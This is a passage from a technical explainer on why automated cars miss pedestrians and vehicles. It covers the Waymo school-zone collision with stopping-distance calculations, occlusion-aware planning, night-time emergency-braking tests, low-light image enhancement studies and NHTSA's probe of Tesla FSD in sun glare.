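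The NTSB has not published an impact speed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the report that companies must file after such a crash, lists a speed of 6 mph. Waymo wrote that report too, so it is not independent evidence.

Philip Koopman, a robotics researcher and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, links the human comparison to a Waymo model called NIEON, which simulates a sober driver who always watches the source of danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested Waymo's software against NIEON in simulations of 16 dangerous situations from real fatal crashes (*Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*). The software prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON 10. The researchers note that no human driver is as consistently attentive as NIEON, which makes it a demanding standard for reactions.

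However, NIEON's simulated human does everything the automated car did before the danger arose, at the same speed. Scanlon and colleagues chose this design to measure only how a driver responds to danger, not how well the driver stays out of it. If Waymo used NIEON for Santa Monica, the simulated human also drove past the queue at 17 mph. In that case, the 14 mph figure shows only that the human would have braked later.

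Koopman's main objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* is that a child appearing between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off, so a careful driver would have taken extra precautions before seeing one. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

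In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, said that the cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. The car that hit her was traveling 8 mph below the limit, but the NTSB has not established whether it had slowed down for the queue or was still speeding up after its turn. Only slowing down for the queue would be a sign of caution.

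In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD can also simulate how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Running it on the Santa Monica collision would address Koopman's objection more directly than the 14 mph figure does.

### What speed and delay change

The braking part of the stopping-distance formula, v²/2a, gives the distance a car needs to stop once the brakes act. At 17 mph (7.6 m/s) and a deceleration of 0.8 g (7.8 m/s²), that distance is 3.7 metres. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres. On Waymo's figures, the car therefore needed about half a metre more to stop before it reached the girl.

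The simulated human driver brakes for only 1.2 metres before hitting the child at 14 mph. If the Waymo car and the human driver brake equally hard, Waymo's claimed advantage comes from starting to brake 2 metres earlier, which takes 0.27 seconds to cover at 7.6 m/s.

Neither agency has published how far away the girl was when she became visible. If the brakes acted 0.2 seconds after she came into view, the car covered 1.5 metres before braking and she appeared about 4.7 metres ahead. The table keeps this distance and the deceleration fixed and varies the approach speed and the delay.

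| Approach speed | Stopping distance, 0.2 s delay | Impact speed, 0.2 s delay | Stopping distance, 0.5 s delay | Impact speed, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | none | 3.5 m | none |
| 12 mph | 2.9 m | none | 4.5 m | none |
| 15 mph | 4.2 m | none | 6.2 m | 11 mph |
| 17 mph | 5.2 m | 6 mph | 7.5 m | 15 mph |
| 20 mph | 6.9 m | 13 mph | 9.6 m | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 10.2 m | 21 mph | 13.5 m | 25 mph |

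At 25 mph, the legal limit at that spot, the car would have hit the girl at 21 mph, which supports Riggs's point. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have stopped half a metre short of her.

The 15 mph result holds for any delay and deceleration, provided they are the same at both speeds. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 15 mph takes less distance (15² = 225) than slowing from 17 to 6 mph (17² − 6² = 253). If Waymo's impact speed is right and the girl had appeared at the same distance, driving 2 mph slower would have avoided the collision. A slower car would also have given her more time to leave its path.

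### The limit set by complete occlusion

A better detector could have helped only after some part of the girl came into view. Training can lower the miss rate for partly hidden people, as the experiments with pasted obstacles showed. But while the Suburban hid all of her, the image could have been identical to one with nobody behind it, and no training can teach a detector to tell identical images apart. Lidar does not remove the problem, because it also needs a clear line of sight.

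A detector can save only a little time by recognising a person before they are fully in view, but that time can matter. A running child who measures half a metre from front to back and moves at 3 m/s takes 0.17 seconds to come fully into view. A detector that recognises the child at the halfway point gains 0.08 seconds over one that needs to see the whole body. At 17 mph, the car travels 0.6 metres in that time, slightly more than the extra distance it needed in Santa Monica.

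If Waymo's car did detect the girl as soon as she began to emerge, a better detector could hardly have detected her any earlier. To stop in time, the car would have had to respond faster after detecting her, drive more slowly or take a position in the lane from which it could see her sooner.

### Planning for people the car cannot see

In occlusion-aware planning, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed treats hidden areas as places where someone might be. A typical method has three steps:

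1. Mark the areas that the sensors cannot see, such as the gap behind a parked van.
2. Assume that a person or vehicle may be there, and calculate every position they could reach in the next few seconds at an assumed top speed.
3. Choose a path and speed that let the vehicle stop before it meets any of them.

The stopping-distance formula gives the highest safe speed if someone could step out at a distance D ahead:

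v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 0.8 g, the limit is about 16 mph at a distance of 4.7 metres, 12 mph at 3 metres and 9.5 mph at 2 metres. D and the permitted speed both approach zero as the car draws level with the gap. A planner that always planned for the worst case would therefore almost stop at every gap between parked cars. Leaving more space to the side helps because a person then needs more time to reach the car's path.

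Researchers try to make such planners less cautious without making them unsafe. The planner in Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova's *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) tracks where hidden road users could be, ruling out places they could not have reached since the sensors last showed those places to be empty. It also prepares a tree of plans that accounts for what the car may or may not see later. This lets it keep an emergency manoeuvre available in case someone appears, without acting from the start as if someone certainly will.

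Nyberg and colleagues tested the planner in a difficult simulated scenario with hidden road users. It adjusted the vehicle's motion in advance and guaranteed that no collision would occur, while driving efficiently. The guarantee holds only if real people move within the planner's assumed limits, and one simulated scenario cannot show how much the method would slow a car in city traffic. In Santa Monica, the girl came out of a vehicle in the queue, so a planner would also have had to allow for passengers getting out, even if its sensors had shown the gap to be empty a few seconds earlier.

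The planner in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) performed well in simulation and in experiments with real vehicles at blind intersections, but it assumes that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes. The researchers acknowledge that this limits its use around pedestrians, whose movements are harder to predict. They suggest that a vehicle could change its path to see more of a hidden area, though this would make driving somewhat less smooth.

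A car can bring a hidden child into view sooner by passing farther from the vehicle that hides them. For example, a child stands 1 metre beyond the rear bumper of an SUV and half a metre back from the line of its side. A car approaches with its sensor 2 metres out from that line. By similar triangles, the child becomes visible when the sensor is 2 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 4 metres from the SUV's rear corner, measured along the road. If the car keeps 1 metre farther out, this distance increases to 6 metres.

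### The question of appropriate caution

NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians in the area. The car's software also chose its speed before the girl appeared, so even a perfect reaction by the detector would not settle that question. The same software runs on an estimated 3,067 vehicles, so a fault in how it chooses speeds near schools could recur elsewhere.

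The girl was hidden, but NHTSA lists other signs of risk nearby: other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Detectors can find these, and a planner can use them as a reason to slow down. NHTSA asked about both steps in questions that Waymo reproduced in a reply. It asked how the cars recognise school zones and determine their speed limits, and how they detect children and groups of children. It also requested video of the 30 seconds before contact and an explanation of the decisions that led to the collision.

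Both investigations were still open in early December 2026. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause and intended to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA had not announced a finding on whether the car had been cautious enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that may illegally pass stopped school buses. Waymo had already issued a software update to correct that behaviour, but most of the recorded violations happened after the company said every affected car had received it.

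## Detecting people and animals at night

At night, a camera can have an unobstructed view of a pedestrian but record too little light to distinguish them from the road. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States and about half of pedestrian injuries occur in the dark.

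### What darkness does to an image

Each pixel of a camera sensor collects photons, the smallest units of light, for as long as the exposure lasts. Photons arrive at random, so two pixels that face equally bright surfaces collect slightly different numbers. If the average count is N, the typical variation is √N, which gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

N ÷ √N = √N

Noise is 1% of the signal in a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and 10% in one that collects 100. The sensor's electronics add further noise, which matters most when the photon count is low.

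A detector can find an outline only if the difference between two surfaces stands out from this noise. Suppose a coat reflects 20% less light than the road behind it. In good light, the counts are about 8,000 for the coat and 10,000 for the road. The difference of 2,000 is about 15 times the typical noise, √(8,000 + 10,000) ≈ 134. In poor light, the counts are 80 and 100, and the difference of 20 is only about 1.5 times the noise. A detector can still find a large shape by averaging over many pixels, but it loses fine detail such as ankles and hands.

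A longer exposure collects more photons. Four times the exposure doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, but it also smears anything that moves. In a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a person crossing 20 metres ahead at 1.5 m/s moves 1 pixel during an exposure of 1/120 second and 4 pixels during 1/30 second. If the car is turning at 10 degrees a second, the longer exposure smears the whole image by about 10 pixels.

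On an unlit road, almost all the light comes from the car's headlamps. This light weakens with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian twice as far away reflects a quarter as much light to each pixel and covers a quarter as many pixels. Low beams don't reach as far as high beams because they point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers.

Higher speeds make people harder to detect at night because the car must detect them from farther away to stop in time. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and hard braking on a dry road, a car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 25 mph and 34 metres from 45 mph. Under the same headlamps, each pixel covering a pedestrian receives about a seventh as many photons at 34 metres as at 12.5 metres.

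### Crashes and track tests in the dark

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes without driver input when it detects an imminent collision. Pedestrian AEB brakes for people as well as vehicles, using cameras, radar or both. Much of the evidence on how it performs at night comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that car insurers fund.

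In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) compared police-reported crashes of vehicles with and without pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB). IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that, in an analysis of nearly 1,500 crashes, vehicles with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. Cicchino also had lighting data for almost 650 of the crashes. Among these, the system reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference at night on unlit roads. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads at night, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

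Speed may explain part of this, because unlit roads are often fast roads and Cicchino also found no benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. Track tests avoid this problem by using the same speeds by day and by night. IIHS repeated its daytime test in full darkness with eight small SUVs. Among the seven that did not rely on radar alone, performance generally fell from the top rating, "superior", to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic", two grades below the top, with low beams.

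The radar-only vehicle, a Volkswagen Taos, did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight result was the worst of the eight. The two best vehicles at night combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two that used only cameras. Results also varied regardless of headlamp quality. A Toyota C-HR with poor headlamps beat all the others on low beams, and the two worst vehicles had headlamps that IIHS rates as good. Differences in software could explain much of this variation.

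Pedestrian autobrake systems have improved at night. When IIHS introduced night ratings in August 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top grade (IIHS, *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022). In AAA's night tests, cars avoided the dummy 60% of the time in 2025, up from none in 2019 (AASHTO Journal, *AAA*), but they were travelling at only about 25 mph (Streetsblog USA, 2025). More than 80% of US pedestrian deaths from 2018 to 2022 occurred on roads with limits of at least 35 mph, where cars have to detect people from farther away.

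A collision can occur in such a test even when the detector finds the dummy, because the detection may come too late or the braking software may reject it for low confidence.

### Reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested for IIHS whether brighter clothing helps, as it should if a lack of light were the only problem. Three 2023 SUVs each drove at 25 mph towards an adult mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers because they move in the pattern of a person walking.

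The researchers also ran the tests with no crosswalk lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in one of 53 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives each car's average reduction in speed with low beams, where 100% means that the car stopped in time.

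| Vehicle and added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

High beams helped both cars slow down for the black clothing. With no street lighting, they raised the CR-V's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the CX-5's from 30% to 68%.

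The reflective strips returned more light to the camera than black cloth does, yet the CX-5 did not brake at all when the pedestrian wore them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate objects rather than as one person. The camera may also have shortened its exposure because of the bright strips, leaving the rest of the body darker. IIHS does not know which explanation is right, but the Forester's results show that a production car can brake for a pedestrian in such clothing.

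Chance could explain why the CR-V did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, because each condition had at most three runs in each of two crossing scenarios. Chance is less likely to explain the results with the strips, because neither car slowed down for them in any run. Road workers wear similar strips, though usually on fluorescent fabric, which the study did not test. AAA's results with high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

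An obvious remedy would be to train detectors on images of people in such clothing. Kidd and Spivey also want testing organisations to vary the clothing, because a standard mannequin may encourage manufacturers to design for it. Robinson and colleagues had made the same complaint about detectors being designed for the COCO benchmark.

### The US braking standard

Nearly all new light vehicles in the United States already have automatic emergency braking under a voluntary agreement. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system can qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test, and the criteria cover only collisions with vehicles.

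NHTSA adopted a much stricter rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, in May 2024. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires automatic braking for pedestrians at speeds between 6 and 45 mph. In the track tests, the car must not touch the mannequin. The night tests are run without rain or fog at no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, with low beams and high beams tested separately.

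The current rule gives large manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply and small ones a year longer. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light. The agency is taking comments before it decides. A court challenge to the rule was on hold in spring 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

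NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says the technology has progressed less than expected. In 2024, the agency had called the standard achievable because many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided the mannequin in its tests. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* gives a less favourable picture of NHTSA's 2023 tests. The smallest and lightest of the five vehicles passed every test, but the other four each failed at least two scenarios. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras and would benefit if manufacturers needed more sensors.

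The pressure group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement reproduced in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group also asks why the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too.

### Grey animals on grey roads

Tesla limits the hours of its driverless taxis partly because of what they may miss at night. In early October 2026, it moved the closing time of its service in Austin, Texas, from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. The service had run until midnight when it opened in June 2025. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla’s robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*,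 notes that Tesla's cars have neither lidar nor radar.

Musk nevertheless says that ordinary cameras work very well in the dark "when the AI is doing the photon count", as Potter quotes him in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. He seems to mean that the network should use the sensor's raw measurements, because the camera's software discards faint differences when it turns them into a picture for people.

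A simple calculation supports part of this claim. Suppose each pixel collects 100 photons from the road and 95 from a kitten, a difference well below the noise in a single pixel. With the 60-degree camera described above, a kitten 30 centimetres long and 15 high covers about 310 pixels at 20 metres. Those pixels would collect 31,000 photons from the road but 1,550 fewer from the kitten, a difference nearly nine times the noise (√31,000 ≈ 176). Software that added up the pixels covering the kitten could detect it even if a person looking at the image could not.

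At 40 metres, an object lit by headlamps covers a quarter as many pixels as at 20 metres, and each pixel receives a quarter as many photons. The difference in brightness between the object and the road is then only about twice the noise. Tarmac also has patches, cracks and shadows that differ in brightness by more than 5%, and averaging doesn't remove them. A detector that reacted to all of them would constantly raise false alarms.

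Lidar does not depend on headlamps or on a difference in colour between a small animal and the road. Waymo's cars carry four lidars, six radars and 13 cameras, and they operate day and night, but operating at night does not prove that they reliably detect small animals. NHTSA is investigating Tesla crashes in poor visibility, including glare.

### Matching the same street by day and by night

Day and night images usually show different streets and different traffic, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of darkness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkDriving*, avoided this by photographing the same scenes twice on a closed test site in China:

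1. A person drove each route at about 9 mph, slowly enough to avoid motion blur.
2. An automated car repeated the route by day and by night, while parked cars stayed in the same positions. At night, its camera took fewer images per second to allow longer exposures.
3. Software paired day and night images from positions at most 5 centimetres apart.
4. Four people removed pairs that did not match, leaving 9,538.

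The night images cover 12 combinations of street lamps and vehicle lights. The labels cover only cars, because the site had little other traffic.

The researchers tested whether enhancement (brightening dark images with software) helps a YOLO11 detector find cars at night. They used two versions of the detector, one trained on COCO's varied photographs and one they fine-tuned on DarkDriving's daytime images. The table gives the AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

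| Night images | Trained on COCO | Fine-tuned on daytime images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| CLIP-LIT | 0.309 | 0.183 |
| EnlightenGAN | 0.291 | 0.093 |
| LLFormer | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Retinexformer | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| LightTheNight | 0.227 | 0.141 |
| SNR-Aware | 0.363 | 0.550 |

Fine-tuning on daytime images almost halved the AP on unaltered night images, even though both sets came from the same site. Five of the six enhancement methods worsened the COCO detector's results. Only SNR-Aware improved them. It estimates the signal-to-noise ratio across the image and uses clearer areas to reconstruct noisy ones.

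SNR-Aware's rise from 0.166 to 0.550 probably overstates the gain a driver could expect elsewhere, because the researchers split each drive at random into training and test images. The method had therefore already trained on daytime views of nearly the same scenes, with the same parked cars.

They also tried SNR-Aware on night images from the nuScenes benchmark, using detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. Brightening the images raised the AP of a camera-only detector from 0.134 to 0.148, and that of a detector combining cameras with radar from 0.435 to 0.481. The gap between the two detectors is far larger than the gain from brightening, though radar is not the only difference between them.

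### Redrawing dark images with an image generator

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, used a different brightening method. They adapted FLUX.2, an image generator, to redraw a dark image under even, neutral light. Because such a model has learned from a huge number of pictures what objects usually look like, it can fill in details that the dark image lacks.

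One study trained a detector on redrawn images from ExDark, a collection of real low-light photographs, and tested it on others redrawn in the same way. The detector reached an mAP of 87.1%, compared with 76.6% for MambaSFLNet, the best of the six other enhancement methods. The AP for people was 85.1%, only 4 percentage points above the best alternative, while the gain was about 18 points for cats and 15 for dogs. The study reports no score for a detector trained on the unaltered photographs, so the benefit over using those is unknown.

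The next test used Virtual KITTI 2, a set of simulated street scenes, and a detector trained only on clear daytime images. It did not include night scenes. Redrawing the images raised the mAP from 0.544 to 0.807 in fog, but lowered it from 0.905 to 0.810 at sunset and from 0.907 to 0.812 in overcast weather. The detector scored about 0.81 on the redrawn images whatever the original conditions, so redrawing helps only when the detector scores lower than that on the original images.

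Finally, the researchers had a simulated car drive around a race track with about 90 traffic cones per lap. They had fine-tuned its detector only on daytime images. These are the average collisions per lap, over five laps:

| Light | Unaltered images | Standard contrast adjustment | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 20.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Sunset | 29.8 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| Night | 29.6 | 31.4 | 22.0 |

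Redrawing the images nearly restored the daytime result, though the car hit more than a fifth of the cones even in daytime. The night figure varied widely between laps, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The sunset result is doubtful because another table in the paper gives 30.4 collisions per lap for continuous redrawing at sunset, about as many as with unaltered images.

Redrawing takes 62 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics card, so Xu and colleagues propose using it only when needed. It would start when the highest confidence score in the image falls below 0.3 and stop when that score rises above 0.5. They checked this rule on recorded data but did not let it control the car. On a real street, a well-lit car with a score of 0.9 would keep the redrawing off even if the detector had missed a pedestrian in the dark beside it.

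### When brightening helps people but not the detector

Brightening can make an image clearer to a person without adding any information. On a screen, pixel values of 5 and 8 out of 255 both look black. Multiplied by 20, they become 100 and 160, which are clearly different greys, but the difference between 5 and 8 was already available to the detector. Multiplication also enlarges the noise, so a signal of 100 with a noise of 10 becomes 2,000 with a noise of 200, and the ratio is still 10. A detector trained on daylight images may benefit from the higher values, but it also receives noise unlike any in its training images.

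Most enhancement methods smooth away image noise. People usually prefer the smoother picture, but smoothing may also remove faint outlines, which can look much like noise. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason MambaSFLNet lowered mean average precision (mAP) in fog from 0.544 to 0.452.

LLFormer's results in DarkDriving fit the same explanation. It reduced the average squared difference from the daytime image roughly fortyfold but halved the COCO detector's AP. Much of the original difference was in overall brightness, so an enhancement method can score well on image quality by correcting brightness, even if it blurs the outlines of the cars.

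Image generators produce sharp outlines that may be wrong. Xu and colleagues found altered lettering and unnatural textures in their redrawn images, and warn that the method could move the edge of an obstacle or remove a faint one. If the dark image contains no trace of a pedestrian, the generator has to fill in the scene from what streets usually look like. Most stretches of road are empty, so it will probably leave the pedestrian out.

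### Other ways to improve detection at night

Real night images give a detector direct practice with noise, headlamp beams and blur. They are scarcer than daytime images, and annotators cannot draw boxes around people they cannot see. These are some of the available collections:

| Dataset | Images | Contents | Matching daytime images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K-dark | 14,000 | real driving | no |
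| nuScenes-night | 4,600 | real driving | no |
| NightCity | 4,297 | real driving | no |
| Dark Zurich | 8,779 | real driving | within metres |
| ExDark | 7,363 | real photographs of 12 kinds of object | no |
| DarkDriving | 19,076, half of them by day | real driving on a test site | within centimetres |

Paired images could solve the labelling problem for objects that stay in place between the two drives, such as parked cars, because an annotator could find the object in the daytime image and copy its box to the night one. This would not work for pedestrians or animals. Neither of the two 2026 experiments compared brightening with the simpler option of training the detector on unaltered night images, so they cannot show which works better.

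Day-to-night translation darkens daytime images and keeps their labels, so it can produce labelled night images of moving people with little effort. The software also has to add noise, because darkening alone leaves the images too clean. A daytime pixel with 10,000 photons has a noise of 100, so dividing its value by 100 gives a signal of 100 with a noise of 1. A real night pixel with 100 photons has a noise of 10. Headlamps and street lamps are harder to imitate than noise because they light some surfaces and leave others black. Wang and colleagues criticise synthetic night images for this reason, though they used darkened daytime images to adapt SNR-Aware to nuScenes. Training a detector on such images would have tested the method more directly, but they did not do this.

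Training a detector and brightening its images can only use the light that reaches the camera. Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they need no headlamps, and a warm kitten can stand out from cool tarmac of the same colour. The detector has to be trained on thermal images, and the camera has to be mounted outside the windscreen because ordinary glass blocks thermal infrared. The contrast also depends on the weather. After a hot day in Austin, the road may be about as warm as the kitten's fur.

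## Sun glare and Tesla's camera-only system: the federal investigation

Too much light can also make a camera fail. When the sun is low and straight ahead, part of the image turns white and the rest loses contrast, so a detector may miss a vehicle in plain view. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes involving Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system in glare, fog and airborne dust.

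### How glare removes contrast

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light levels that a camera can record in one image. A pixel can record only a limited number of photons, and electronic noise hides the faintest signals. If a pixel can record up to 10,000 photons and its noise in the dark is equivalent to 5 photons, its dynamic range is 2,000 to 1. The brightness range of a street with the sun in view can be many times larger.

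Once a pixel is full, more light doesn't change its reading, which engineers call clipping. In the invented example below, pixel values run from 0 to 255, and 255 means 10,000 photons or more.

| Surface | Photons arriving at normal exposure | Pixel value | Pixel value at one-eighth exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky near the sun | 80,000 | 255 | 255 |
| White truck in front of it | 60,000 | 255 | 191 |
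| Wall in shade | 800 | 20 | 3 |
| Pedestrian in front of the wall | 640 | 16 | 2 |

At normal exposure, the truck sends a quarter less light to the camera than the sky does, but the camera records both as 255. A detector's filters respond to differences between pixels, and here the difference is zero. Averaging helped with the kitten in the dark, but it does not help here because the truck and the sky both average 255. Training cannot recover the truck's outline from these pixels. The detector can only use what is outside the clipped area, such as the truck's wheels or its shadow on the road.

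The camera can make the truck visible again by shortening its exposure, but this makes the pedestrian in the shade harder to see. At one-eighth of the exposure, the truck has a value of 191 and stands out clearly from the sky. However, each pixel now receives only 80 photons from the pedestrian and 100 from the wall, so the difference between them falls from 4.2 times the noise to 1.5 times, as low as in the earlier example of a coat in poor light.

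Many car cameras avoid this choice by combining a long and a short exposure. Adding an exposure one hundredth as long would extend the range in this example to 200,000 to 1. However, objects move between the two exposures, which can blur or double their edges.

Stray light causes a separate problem. Some sunlight scatters off dust and scratches on the windscreen or reflects between the parts of the lens, and lands far from the sun's position in the image. Suppose it adds 5,000 photons to every pixel in the shaded area at normal exposure. The wall then gives 5,800 and the pedestrian 5,640. The difference is still 160 photons, but the noise rises from 38 to 107, so the difference is again only 1.5 times the noise. Software can subtract the extra 5,000 photons but not the noise they add. Some contrast remains, so a detector can still find a large shape by averaging, and training on images with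 stray light could improve its chances.

Fog and dust also reduce contrast without removing it at once. Their particles scatter light from an object out of its path and send other light into the camera. In even fog, contrast falls with distance d as:

C = C₀ × e^(−3d/V)

Here C₀ is the contrast in clear air and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a car 25 metres ahead keeps 47% of its contrast and a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22%. Slowing down helps in fog because the car can then stop within its detection range. It helps less with a clipped region, which can hide near objects as well as far ones.

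### From four crashes to nine

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The company began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

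On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, and the number of deaths was still one. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, including 2025 and 2026 models.

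NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, also reports that Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Glare can cause either failure, because a low sun can hide a vehicle for longer than a tracker can follow it without a new detection.

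NHTSA has not said how many of the nine crashes involved glare and how many involved fog or dust. It also has not published the camera images, which might show whether the undetected vehicles lay in clipped regions or whether the detector failed to use contrast that was there. The public evidence therefore connects the crashes to poor visibility but does not show whether clipping or a detector failure caused them.

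The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A crash rate also requires mileage. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, with its other assistance systems and by hand. Those figures would allow a comparison of crash rates, but not specifically in poor visibility.

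### Warning the driver when the cameras see poorly

The alleged defect is a failure of degradation detection, a system meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Tesla added it in a software update when the company switched to cameras alone. FSD needs the system because its object detector can return an empty list both when the road is empty and when glare hides the road.

Software can easily measure some signs of degradation, such as the number of clipped pixels. A gradual loss of contrast is harder to judge, because a grey road under a grey sky has little contrast even in clear air. A system that warns too readily will annoy drivers, who may learn to ignore it. As with an object detector, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

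In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. At highway speed, such a late warning leaves too little time to stop. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a driver who needs 2 seconds to look up and brake travels 58 metres before the brakes act. Hard braking on a dry road takes another 54 metres. To avoid hitting a stopped vehicle, the driver would need a warning at least 112 metres away, or 3.9 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at that speed.

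On 27 June 2024, Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. The next day, it began developing an update to degradation detection. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That does not mean it would have prevented those three, and it implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six.

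NHTSA opened the engineering analysis with a second document of the same title, in which it extended its concern to the updated version of degradation detection. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it, and it planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla to explain the changes and provide any tests of their effect on drivers. The agency writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

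The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that included a video about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed these statements would have less reason to watch the road closely in fog.

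A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so it would have to slow down or stop when its cameras have poor visibility. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA also asked about the automated driving system the company is developing from FSD, and cited the visibility investigation.

### Counting photons

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had made a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that, in NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates the degradation that glare causes.

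The name and Musk's remarks about driving in the dark suggest that the neural network uses the sensor's raw readings. This could help with some glare, because camera software normally compresses thousands of brightness levels into 256 and may turn everything above a certain level white. If that level is 8,000 photons, readings of 9,000 and 9,800 both become 255, but they remain different in the raw data.

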